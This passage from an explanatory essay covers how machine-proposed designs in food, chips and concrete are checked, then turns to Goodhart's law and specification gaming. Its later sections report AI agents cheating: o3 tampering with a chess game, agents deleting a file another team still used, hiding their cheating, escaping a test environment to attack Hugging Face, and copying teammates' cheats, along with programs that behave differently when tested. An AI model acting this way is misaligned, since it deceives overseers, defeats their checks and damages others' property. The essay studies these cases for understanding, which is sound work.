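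Food law in the United States and the European Union regulates ingredients and their uses, whether a chef or a program proposed the recipe. Under the American rules, set out in FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)*, any substance that a company intentionally adds to food is a *food additive* and needs FDA approval before sale, unless qualified experts generally recognise it as safe for its intended use or another exception applies.

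A substance can qualify as GRAS through common use in food before 1958 or through scientific evidence. The scientific route requires as much evidence as an additive approval does, and the data are usually public. The main difference from additive approval is that a company can reach the GRAS conclusion itself and doesn't currently have to tell the FDA.

In August 2026 the FDA proposed to make that notice mandatory. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), the exceptions include substances the FDA has already authorised by regulation, and substances already on sale would need only a shorter filing. Companies would still make the first safety judgement, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*. They could also keep selling a substance while the FDA reviews the notice, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS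 No More?*, which predicts a legal challenge. Public comments are due by 9 December 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026). If the FDA adopts the rule unchanged, companies will have about 20 months from its publication to comply.

Many flavourings reach the American market through the GRAS ("generally recognized as safe") route. The Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association, a trade body, has run an expert panel to review them since 1960. The panel's members know the subject well, but the industry pays for the review of its own products.

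The EU gives companies less discretion. A food that people in the EU did not eat to a significant degree before 15 May 1997 counts as a *novel food* and needs authorisation, normally after the European Food Safety Authority has assessed it. Individual flavouring chemicals must appear on an EU list. Extracts of ordinary foods usually don't need approval.

A surprising recipe may therefore get very little official scrutiny. NotMilk's pineapple and cabbage are long-established foods, so combining them wouldn't normally require approval in either place. But a new aroma molecule chosen from the principal odor map would need safety evidence even if it had a familiar smell such as vanilla.

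The amount of an ingredient also matters. An amount of vitamin B3 that is safe in a bowl of cereal might not be safe in the Leuven group's alcohol-free drinks if people have several in an evening. Too much nicotinic acid, the form of B3 the group used, makes the skin flush.

Approved ingredients can also react to form harmful substances. Sodium benzoate, a preservative, and vitamin C are both legal in soft drinks, but together they can form traces of benzene, which causes cancer. Heat and light make this more likely. Checking each ingredient separately doesn't reveal the problem, so someone has to know about the reaction or measure benzene in the stored drink.

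### Removing bits from a Google processor

An arithmetic circuit is much easier to check, because engineers can state exactly what it should compute. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve one in its AI processors (TPUs). AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that runs an evolutionary search on code, with language models proposing the changes. The circuit was part of the unit that multiplies matrices, and engineers had already optimised it heavily. The goal was to reduce its area and power use without changing what it does. *AlphaEvolve*, the technical paper, reports that the system found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

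A circuit can have more bits than it needs. Suppose it multiplies two 4-bit numbers, each between 0 and 15. The largest answer is 225, which fits in 8 bits because they can hold values up to 255. If the designer allowed 10 bits for the answer, the top two are always zero, and removing them makes the circuit smaller without changing any result. Removing a third bit would save more space but make every answer above 127 wrong.

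A computer can test this circuit on all 256 pairs of inputs. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion pairs a second. Engineers can test a random sample instead, but it may miss a rare error. Intel's early Pentium processors got roughly one random division in nine billion slightly wrong because a table in the chip lacked a few entries. A million random tests would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding the fault. Intel took a $475 million charge for the fault in 1994.

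*Equivalence checking* can prove that two circuits agree on every input. Software combines the old circuit and the new one into a single logical formula and asks whether there is any input x for which

old(x) ≠ new(x)

A solver then either finds such an input or proves that none exists. It doesn't have to try every input separately, because a single logical step can cover a huge group of them. In the small example, proving that no answer exceeds 225 also proves that the top two bits are zero for all 256 pairs. Large multipliers can still take too long to check, in which case engineers split the problem into parts.

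Such a proof shows only that the new circuit matches the old one. It doesn't cover speed or heat, and if the old circuit has a mistake, the new one has it too. The AlphaEvolve paper reports that the final circuit had to pass "robust verification methods" and that TPU designers confirmed it was correct. Its account of the circuit doesn't name the methods.

It does disclose that the ordinary software that turns circuit code into logic gates found the same saving independently. AlphaEvolve's advantage was finding it earlier in the design process. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. If he meant this circuit, "counterintuitive" seems too strong a word for a change that a standard tool also made. He may have meant a later one, since AlphaEvolve is now in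 regular use for TPU design, but the announcement gives no figures for the area or power the circuit saved.

Google also made some AlphaEvolve proposals safer by limiting what they could affect. One was a formula for choosing which data-centre machine should get the next job. Google's scheduler first picks out the machines that can run the job, and the formula only ranks those, so a bad formula might waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine that couldn't run it. Google tested the formula on recent workloads kept out of the search, then used it across all its data centres, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

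Google checked another change, to the code that runs part of a language model, by comparing every version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version, which ran 32% faster, was correct for all inputs.

A circuit with correct logic still needs a layout that a factory can make. A *design-rule check* compares the layout with the factory's geometric limits, such as the minimum width of a wire. In a pixelated radio circuit, two metal squares that touch only at a corner would break that rule, because the metal has no width at that point. The check doesn't measure performance, so a useless layout can pass. Engineers estimate performance with a full physical simulation, but its accuracy depends on how well they have described the materials and the circuit's surroundings.

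Measuring the finished chip can reveal effects that the simulation left out. Chips vary, so engineers test more than one, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A fault found at this stage can delay the project by months, because the factory has to make the chip again.

### From concrete samples to a floor

Researchers have used machine learning to search for strong concrete mixes with less cement, because cement production causes about 8% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Engineers have to make a mix, let it harden and crush it to find out whether it is strong enough, since this can't be proved by logic.

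*Accelerated Design and Deployment of Low-Carbon Concrete for Data Centers* (Ge, Goodwin and colleagues, 2022) describes a generative model trained on 1,030 records of older concrete mixes. Given a strength, an age and an environmental impact, the model produced a recipe to match. One recipe had 186 kilograms of cement per cubic metre, 237 of slag (a by-product of steelmaking) and 107 of fly ash (from coal power stations). Cement made up only 35% of the binding ingredients. The amounts were new, but the concrete industry already used slag and fly ash as cement substitutes.

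The team also trained a network to predict strength, but its predictions of 28-day strength were wrong by 6 megapascals on average. A mix with a predicted strength of 40 megapascals could easily have reached only 34. The mixes therefore needed laboratory tests, in which five of the machine's mixes exceeded their requirements. Ozinga, a concrete supplier, used those five to write recipes suited to local conditions, and builders used the recipes in a Meta data centre in DeKalb, Illinois.

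Meta's later searches used Bayesian optimisation. In *Sustainable Concrete via Bayesian Optimization*, Ament, Witte and colleagues (2023) sought mixes with high strength after one day, high strength after 28 days and low carbon emissions. They looked for *Pareto-optimal* mixes, for which no other mix does better on one objective without doing worse on another. They cast two-inch cubes of mortar, which is concrete without the gravel, and crushed three at each of four ages up to 28 days. The machine's mixes gave better trade-offs than a random set or a set based on industry practice.

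*BOxCrete* (Baten, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. Its Gaussian process, trained on 123 mixes, predicted the strength of unseen mixes with an R² of 0.94. That figure combines all ages, and because concrete gets stronger as it hardens, a model can score well partly by tracking age. At 28 days alone, R² was 0.89 and the typical error was about 820 pounds per square inch (psi).

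An error of that size is too large for builders to rely on the model alone. Suppose a floor needs 4,000 psi and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 820. A mix with a predicted strength of exactly 4,000 has a 50% chance of being too weak. For a 95% chance of success, the prediction would have to be at least

4,000 + 1.645 × 820 ≈ 5,350 psi

Crushing samples of the actual concrete mix to test its strength lets the builder use a smaller safety margin. A larger margin might require extra cement, which would add to the emissions the search is meant to reduce.

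All the test mixes came from the same laboratory as the training data, and Baten and colleagues warn that the model may not work well for other materials. They also leave out durability and workability (how easily workers can place and finish the concrete). Meta's announcement of the software does list a prediction of *slump*, the distance a cone of wet concrete sinks when someone lifts the mould away.

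The floor of a data centre has to be flat and smooth, so the workability of the concrete matters a good deal. Meta (2025) describes how its partners tested a mix for a site in Rosemount, Minnesota. Experts reviewed the formulas that did well in the laboratory and adjusted some of them. The supplier, Amrize, and the building contractor then made trial slabs to see how the concrete handled. When the trials succeeded, they used the concrete in a support section of one building's floor. The project tested more than 100 recipes in the laboratory, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Garg’s AI-optimized concrete in datacenter construction collaboration wins Project of the Year*.

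The pour used 570 cubic yards of concrete, according to Amrize's *Concrete, now with AI. See how at the new Meta data center*. If the floor is six inches thick, that would cover about 31,000 square feet, roughly 4% of the 715,000-square-foot data centre. An Amrize manager says some of the model's predictions "may not be achievable in the field", so staff told the team which part of a range to aim for.

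Building Design+Construction's *Meta data center to use an AI-optimized concrete mix* reports that the mix reached 4,000 psi 43% faster than the original floor mix and shrank 9.5% less. It also reports a 35% cut in the data centre's carbon footprint, but Amrize's page gives 35% as the reduction for the mix. Ament and colleagues attribute 20 to 30% of the emissions from building a data centre to concrete, so a 35% cut in the concrete's emissions would reduce the construction total by about 7 to 10.5%, even if the new mix replaced all the concrete.

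Meta's *AI for American Produced Cement and Concrete* (March 2026) announced that the mix had qualified for more areas of the site and that Quadrel, a software company, had built Meta's earlier open-source model into tools that concrete producers use every day. Meta stresses that mixes found this way still need laboratory validation, field trials and an engineer's approval, and must comply with building codes.

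Checks continue during construction, because materials and weather vary. The American Concrete Institute's code generally requires at least one strength sample for every 150 cubic yards, which would mean at least four samples for the Rosemount pour. The main strength result usually arrives after 28 days, by which time the concrete is already part of the building.

Durability takes much longer to establish. A laboratory can freeze and thaw a sample 300 times, but this only roughly imitates decades of winters. Slag and fly ash have a long record in ordinary concrete, which is better evidence of how a floor will age than a strength model's predictions. An entirely new binder proposed by a search would have no such record.

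### How completely can people state the requirement?

The three industries differ most in how much of the requirement they can write down and test in advance.

| Proposal | Requirement | Most direct check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit change | Same answer as before for every input | Proof of equivalence | Faults in the old circuit, variation between chips |
| Concrete floor | Set strength by a set day, smooth finish | Crushed samples and trial slabs | Wear over decades |
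| Yogurt | Safe to eat, and people like it | Safety tests and blind tastings | Rare or slow harm, whether people keep buying it |

Each industry can check some requirements more fully than others. A food company can check a label against a list of allergens almost completely, but it can't write down everything that makes a yogurt pleasant. Chip engineers can prove that a multiplier gives the right answers, but not that the processor will suit the programs people want to run in five years.

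How much checking a design needs also depends on how easily a mistake can be undone. A shop can take an unpopular yogurt off its shelves in a day, so a company can reasonably start selling it while unsure how many people will like it. A fault in a circuit or a floor is expensive to correct, which justifies more checking beforehand. Slow harm from an ingredient is worse still, because a recall can't help people who have already eaten it for years.

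## When does a design meet its objective and miss what people wanted?

In the yogurt study, the panel scored consistency, creaminess, tanginess and uniformity, and the formula compared each score with its target. A yogurt that hit all four targets would get a perfect score of 1 even if it tasted of cardboard, because the formula has no term for unpleasant flavours.

The same team did score unpleasant flavours, or off-notes, in its cottage cheese. The target was 0 and the starting recipe scored 7 out of 15. Suppose a yogurt matched its four targets exactly but had off-notes of 7, and the formula counted off-notes as a fifth attribute with equal weight. The yogurt's utility would be

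(4 × 1 + (1 − 7/15)) / 5 ≈ 0.907

That is higher than 0.850, the best score of the food scientist who worked from scratch on the original formula. For a fair comparison, the scientist's yogurt should get a fifth attribute too, but even with no off-notes it would score (4 × 0.850 + 1)/5 = 0.88, which is still lower. The off-notes would need about 24% of the total weight, rather than 20%, before the scientist's clean-tasting yogurt came out ahead. This example only illustrates how the formula works, and there is no evidence that the real yogurt tasted bad.

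The scoring formula doesn't include price or nutrition. If the 0.983 yogurt from the sixth batch had cost half as much to make as the 0.992 winner, the program would still have ranked it lower. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method to improve cost or palatability at the expense of nutrition. But a property left out of the objective doesn't always get worse. The winning recipe had 73% less salt than the starting one, although nobody had asked for a reduction.

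### Goodhart's law

Researchers call the general problem *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and the food studies include examples of three.

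In the *regressional* form, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so the highest-scoring designs tend to be good but also to have scores raised by noise. The optimizer's curse is a case of this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player.

In the *extremal* form, the search pushes the proxy beyond the range where anyone had observed its link to the goal. The beer model was trained only on commercial beers, so it would have rated a beer that smelled of nail polish as highly as a good one.

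The *causal* form arises when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Beer reviewers gave higher scores to expensive beers, but a brewer can't improve a lager by raising its price. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar risk in training language models. If informative answers tend to be longer, a model that scores answers may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training a language model to raise that score would then produce longer answers that are no better.

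The *adversarial* form needs a second party with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A yogurt recipe has no goals, so this form could arise in the yogurt study only through people, such as a supplier paid according to the taste score.

How much damage a proxy does depends partly on how large its errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simplest case,

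M = G + ξ

where M is the proxy, G is the goal and ξ is the error. If the errors follow a bell curve, only a very weak version of the law applies. A higher M still goes with a higher G on average, although G improves by less than M does. The law becomes much stronger if huge errors are common enough, or more exactly if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Among the designs with the highest scores, a higher M then goes with a *lower* G.

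A longer search usually gives a better result when the scoring errors are small and ordinary, but it can give a worse one when the scoring program has a rare, serious fault. Suppose that one design in 1,000 triggers such a fault and gets an enormous score regardless of its quality. Someone who tests 30 designs at random has a 3% chance of hitting the fault, while someone who tests 10,000 is almost certain to hit it and will then report a faulty score as the best result.

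### What happens to attributes that the objective omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a result about omissions like the missing off-notes. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. They assume that more of any attribute is always better, that limited resources force trade-offs, and that the machine keeps going until it can't raise the objective any further.

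Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an included attribute. That raises the objective, so the process hasn't settled yet.

One example is a program that ranks posts on a website. The designer wants to maximize the sum of four values: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community. The squares of these values can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The program's objective includes only revenue and engagement, partly because well-being is hard to measure.

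Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none of the four can fall below zero. The table shows what happens if each pair changes together.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

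Raising the objective from 2 to 10 also raises the total from 16 to 20. After that, the total falls as the objective rises. The last step adds about 1% to the objective and lowers the total by almost two points. A designer who looked only at the first half of the run would conclude that the objective worked.

In the table the loss is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be as large as you like. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must become impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Then, whatever level of well-being the person names, the machine is guaranteed to end up below that level if the floor is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of this kind.

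The yogurt formula doesn't fit these assumptions. It sets a target consistency of 12 rather than maximizing consistency, so once a recipe meets all four targets, making something else worse can't improve its score. The formula doesn't penalize off-notes, but it doesn't push them up either. The basil chemscore was closer to the theorem's assumptions, since it always rose with aroma per gram and didn't include the size of the plant. Setting a target instead of maximizing therefore removes some of the danger, provided people know what the target should be.

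People can have ordinary reasons for leaving something important out of an objective. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives with contracts, which also have to turn broad intentions into specific terms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list reasons why contracts have gaps, including mistakes, the cost of drafting and terms that nobody could enforce. A yogurt company could probably list twenty things it wants from a yogurt, but a tasting panel would take much longer to assess each batch if it had to score all twenty.

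### From evolved circuits to code that fooled its scorer

*Specification gaming* means meeting a stated objective in a way that the person who set it did not want. Researchers also call it *reward hacking*, particularly when the objective is a score used in training.

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used evolutionary search to configure a reprogrammable chip. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one, using 100 cells in a corner of the chip and no clock. The program tested every candidate on the chip itself. After several thousand generations he had a circuit that worked and used surprisingly few cells. A few of these cells had no wired path to the output, but the circuit got worse when he disabled them, so they must have influenced the others through some physical side effect. The circuit also did worse when he moved it to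 another part of the chip, and it worked properly only within a limited temperature range.

Thompson had asked for a circuit that worked on that chip, in that room, and he got one. An engineer who wanted to manufacture the design would have needed it to work on thousands of chips, which wasn't part of the objective. Thompson later scored each circuit on several chips at different temperatures. This made the circuits more robust, but scoring each one required more equipment and more tests.

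*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories of this kind from researchers who run evolutionary searches. In one, a program that repairs software had to fix a sorting routine, and the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. The program produced a routine that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers to be out of order.

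Another story comes from Charles Ofria, who was studying small self-copying programs. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied faster. The programs soon evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs and to copy themselves quickly the rest of the time. This behaviour arose without anyone designing it, because only mutants that happened to react this way to the test inputs survived.

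The collection also includes stories with better outcomes. One team searched for ways a six-legged robot could walk after damage, sorting the gaits by how much each foot touched the ground. The researchers didn't expect to find a gait in which no foot ever touched the ground, but the search found one where the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Lehman and colleagues selected 32 stories from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. It shows that such cases occur in many laboratories, but not how often, because nobody submits the runs in which nothing odd happened.

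In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to rewrite the code that runs on graphics processors. Sakana reported programs that were 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Within a day or so, outside users found that one program listed as about 150 times faster was about three times slower. Sakana explained that the system had found a fault in the scoring code, which let some programs read the right answer from memory, where an earlier calculation had left it, and pass the correctness check without doing the calculation themselves. The company apologised, repaired the scorer and revised its claims.

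Google's AlphaEvolve searches for faster code in a similar way, and Google had human experts confirm the final version of its language-model code. Sakana's scorer also checked correctness, but such a check is reliable only if the code under test can't interfere with it.

### How often do AI agents cheat?

An AI agent, a language model that can run commands and use other software, has more opportunities to meet its objective and miss what people wanted than a program that adjusts seven ingredients. Palisade Research told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, a program they couldn't beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. The models had no honest way to win, so the 88% is not a guide to how agents behave on ordinary work.

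The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures something closer to that. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds results for several more models.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
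|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These averages can hide cheating concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. The margins of error are also wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%. The order of the models near the top is therefore unreliable, though the gap between the top and the bottom is reliable. Faisal notes that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but pays for its public ones itself.

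Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This resembles the website example more than Sakana's, since the agent did free the space. The damage was to something the instruction hadn't mentioned.

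Cheating rates differ between tests and tasks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates from AISI's cybersecurity tests of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The models often did not admit afterwards that they had cheated.

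Cheating can also distort measurements of ability. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. More than a third of the passes were therefore not evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure.

### Do good surprises and specification gaming have the same cause?

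One view is that the same process produced the cookie with cayenne and the empty list. A search keeps whatever scores well, and the score doesn't measure whether people would approve of how a design achieved it. If a faulty tablet in Google's canteen had recorded a 7 for every cookie with orange extract, the same calculation that led the program to cayenne would have led it to recommend more orange extract. On this view, people can separate welcome surprises from unwelcome ones only with a check that isn't part of the objective.

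Whether a design that meets its objective is also what people wanted depends on their purposes. The best evidence for this is in Lehman and colleagues' collection, which sorts its stories into four groups, including badly chosen objectives, exploited software faults and results that exceeded expectations. The same kind of algorithm produced all of them. The robot that walked on its elbows and the routine that returned an empty list both satisfied a literal requirement in an unexpected way, but only the robot pleased the researchers. Sakana's case also supports this, because the scorer gave high marks to fake improvements and would have given them to real ones.

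If a team runs its search again every time a design fails the laboratory's final check, it ends up optimising for that check too. Suppose a bad design has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If all the designs are bad, the chance that at least one passes within 50 attempts is 92%. A team can avoid this by limiting the number of attempts or by keeping a second check in reserve.

The opposing view is that recipe searches, such as the yogurt study with its thirty recipes, are weak evidence about how agents act in open settings. The program in that study could only change the amounts of seven ingredients within fixed limits, so it could affect the panel's scores only by changing the yogurt. An agent with access to files and the internet may be able to change the score itself, as o3 did at chess. Faisal describes a far more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity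 test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer.

Experiments also support the view that cheating is something particular systems learn rather than a general result of optimisation. All 20 of Gray Swan's models faced the same 25 scenarios, but their cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. The rates would probably be closer together if cheating came simply from giving a capable system an incomplete objective. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that AISI's researchers suspect training methods are the cause.

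Agents can also pick up cheating from each other. In experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that 33% cheated in the first round, when they had no earlier work to look at. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. The habit carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

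A defender of the first view can reply that training is also a search with a score. If a model got high marks in training for work that only looked finished, training selected for cheating, much as Ofria's test selected for programs that reacted to the test. Faisal mentions Anthropic research published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Such selection would explain the differences between companies, since they train their models on different tasks and score them differently.

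That reply seems right to me as far as the mechanism goes, but it concedes something important.

The comparison here is with the agent's training rather than its task. The recipe studies are good evidence that a score alone can't show why a design did well, but poor evidence of how frequent or harmful specification gaming will be in a system that can run code.

A team could test how much the setting matters by giving a language model the same formulation task twice, with the same objective. In one version the model could only choose ingredient amounts, and in the other it could also access the file that held the scores. Any difference in cheating would come from the larger design space.

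### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious way to repair the yogurt formula is to include off-notes as an attribute. But each extra attribute takes the panel more time and reduces the weight of the others. With five equally weighted attributes, an off-note score of 7 lowers the utility by 0.093, but with ten it lowers it by only 0.047, so a long list can make each serious fault look minor. Someone also has to think of the missing attribute, and in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model a single omission is enough to cause the problem.

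The team could avoid the dilution with a hard constraint, rejecting any yogurt with off-notes above 2 or ingredients above a set price, however well it scored otherwise. But a sharp limit can accept one recipe and reject another that is almost the same. If the panel's scores are off by half a point, a recipe with true off-notes of 1.8 will sometimes fail. A limit also removes part of the design space, and the best designs may be in that part, as the fuel-assembly study found with its 16 absorber rods.

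Constraints work best when a program enforces them. Kouremetis's team instead used a written instruction telling agents to solve each task legitimately. With the strictest version, which listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models a stricter instruction made cheating more common. Agents also switched from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. Blocking the network would have stopped all web searches, including legitimate ones.

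Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider requiring the machine to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain. But in the website example there would be no gain, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 available units, and revenue and engagement can't rise without taking some of those 98. The designer would also need a way to hold unlisted attributes constant.

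Another remedy is to let people intervene during the search, as the chefs did when they edited Google's cookie recipes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who can regularly change the objective or stop the machine can guarantee an improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources, moves slowly compared with how often the person checks, and has an objective that includes whatever the person currently cares about most.

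"Cares about most" here refers to the attribute for which a small increase brings the most extra benefit per unit of resources used. In the website example, this ratio is 1/(2s), where s is the attribute's current value. The ratio is 0.5 for revenue, which has a value of 1, and 0.07 for well-being, which has a value of 7, so revenue is the right thing to raise at first. When all four values reach 5, the ratios are equal and the designer should stop, with a total of 20.

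Combining intervention with the broad constraint also reaches 20. The designer first lets the machine trade revenue against diversity while engagement and well-being stay fixed, and revenue and diversity both end at 5. The machine then trades engagement against well-being in the same way. But this requires the designer to measure all four attributes, and two were left out because measuring all four was difficult.

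When the aim is to find something unexpected, a human editor who rejects whatever looks wrong will prevent some specification gaming but also lose some good ideas, such as Jeanette Harris's cardamom cookie. It therefore makes sense to edit for safety and let tasters judge the rest.

Feedback about rejected designs can also backfire, depending on the system that receives it. A Gaussian process treats a rejected recipe as a low score and lowers its predictions for similar ones. But most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down. Such agents may take ideas from a shared record of rejected cheats, so deleting rejected work could be safer than labelling it.

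The last option is to keep objectives separate, as Meta did when it looked for Pareto-optimal concrete mixes, instead of combining them into one number. A yogurt company could do the same with taste, price and salt, so that a recipe's good texture couldn't offset its high price in a single score.

The drawback of this approach is that the search no longer produces a single winner. If a team makes 30 random recipes and their scores on each objective are unrelated, about four will be Pareto-optimal with two objectives, meaning that no other recipe beats them on every objective. With three objectives the number rises to about nine, and with four to about 14. The team then has to choose among these recipes by deciding how much taste it would give up for a cheaper yogurt. A team that uses a single scoring formula also makes that decision, but it does so when it sets the weights, before tasting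 anything.
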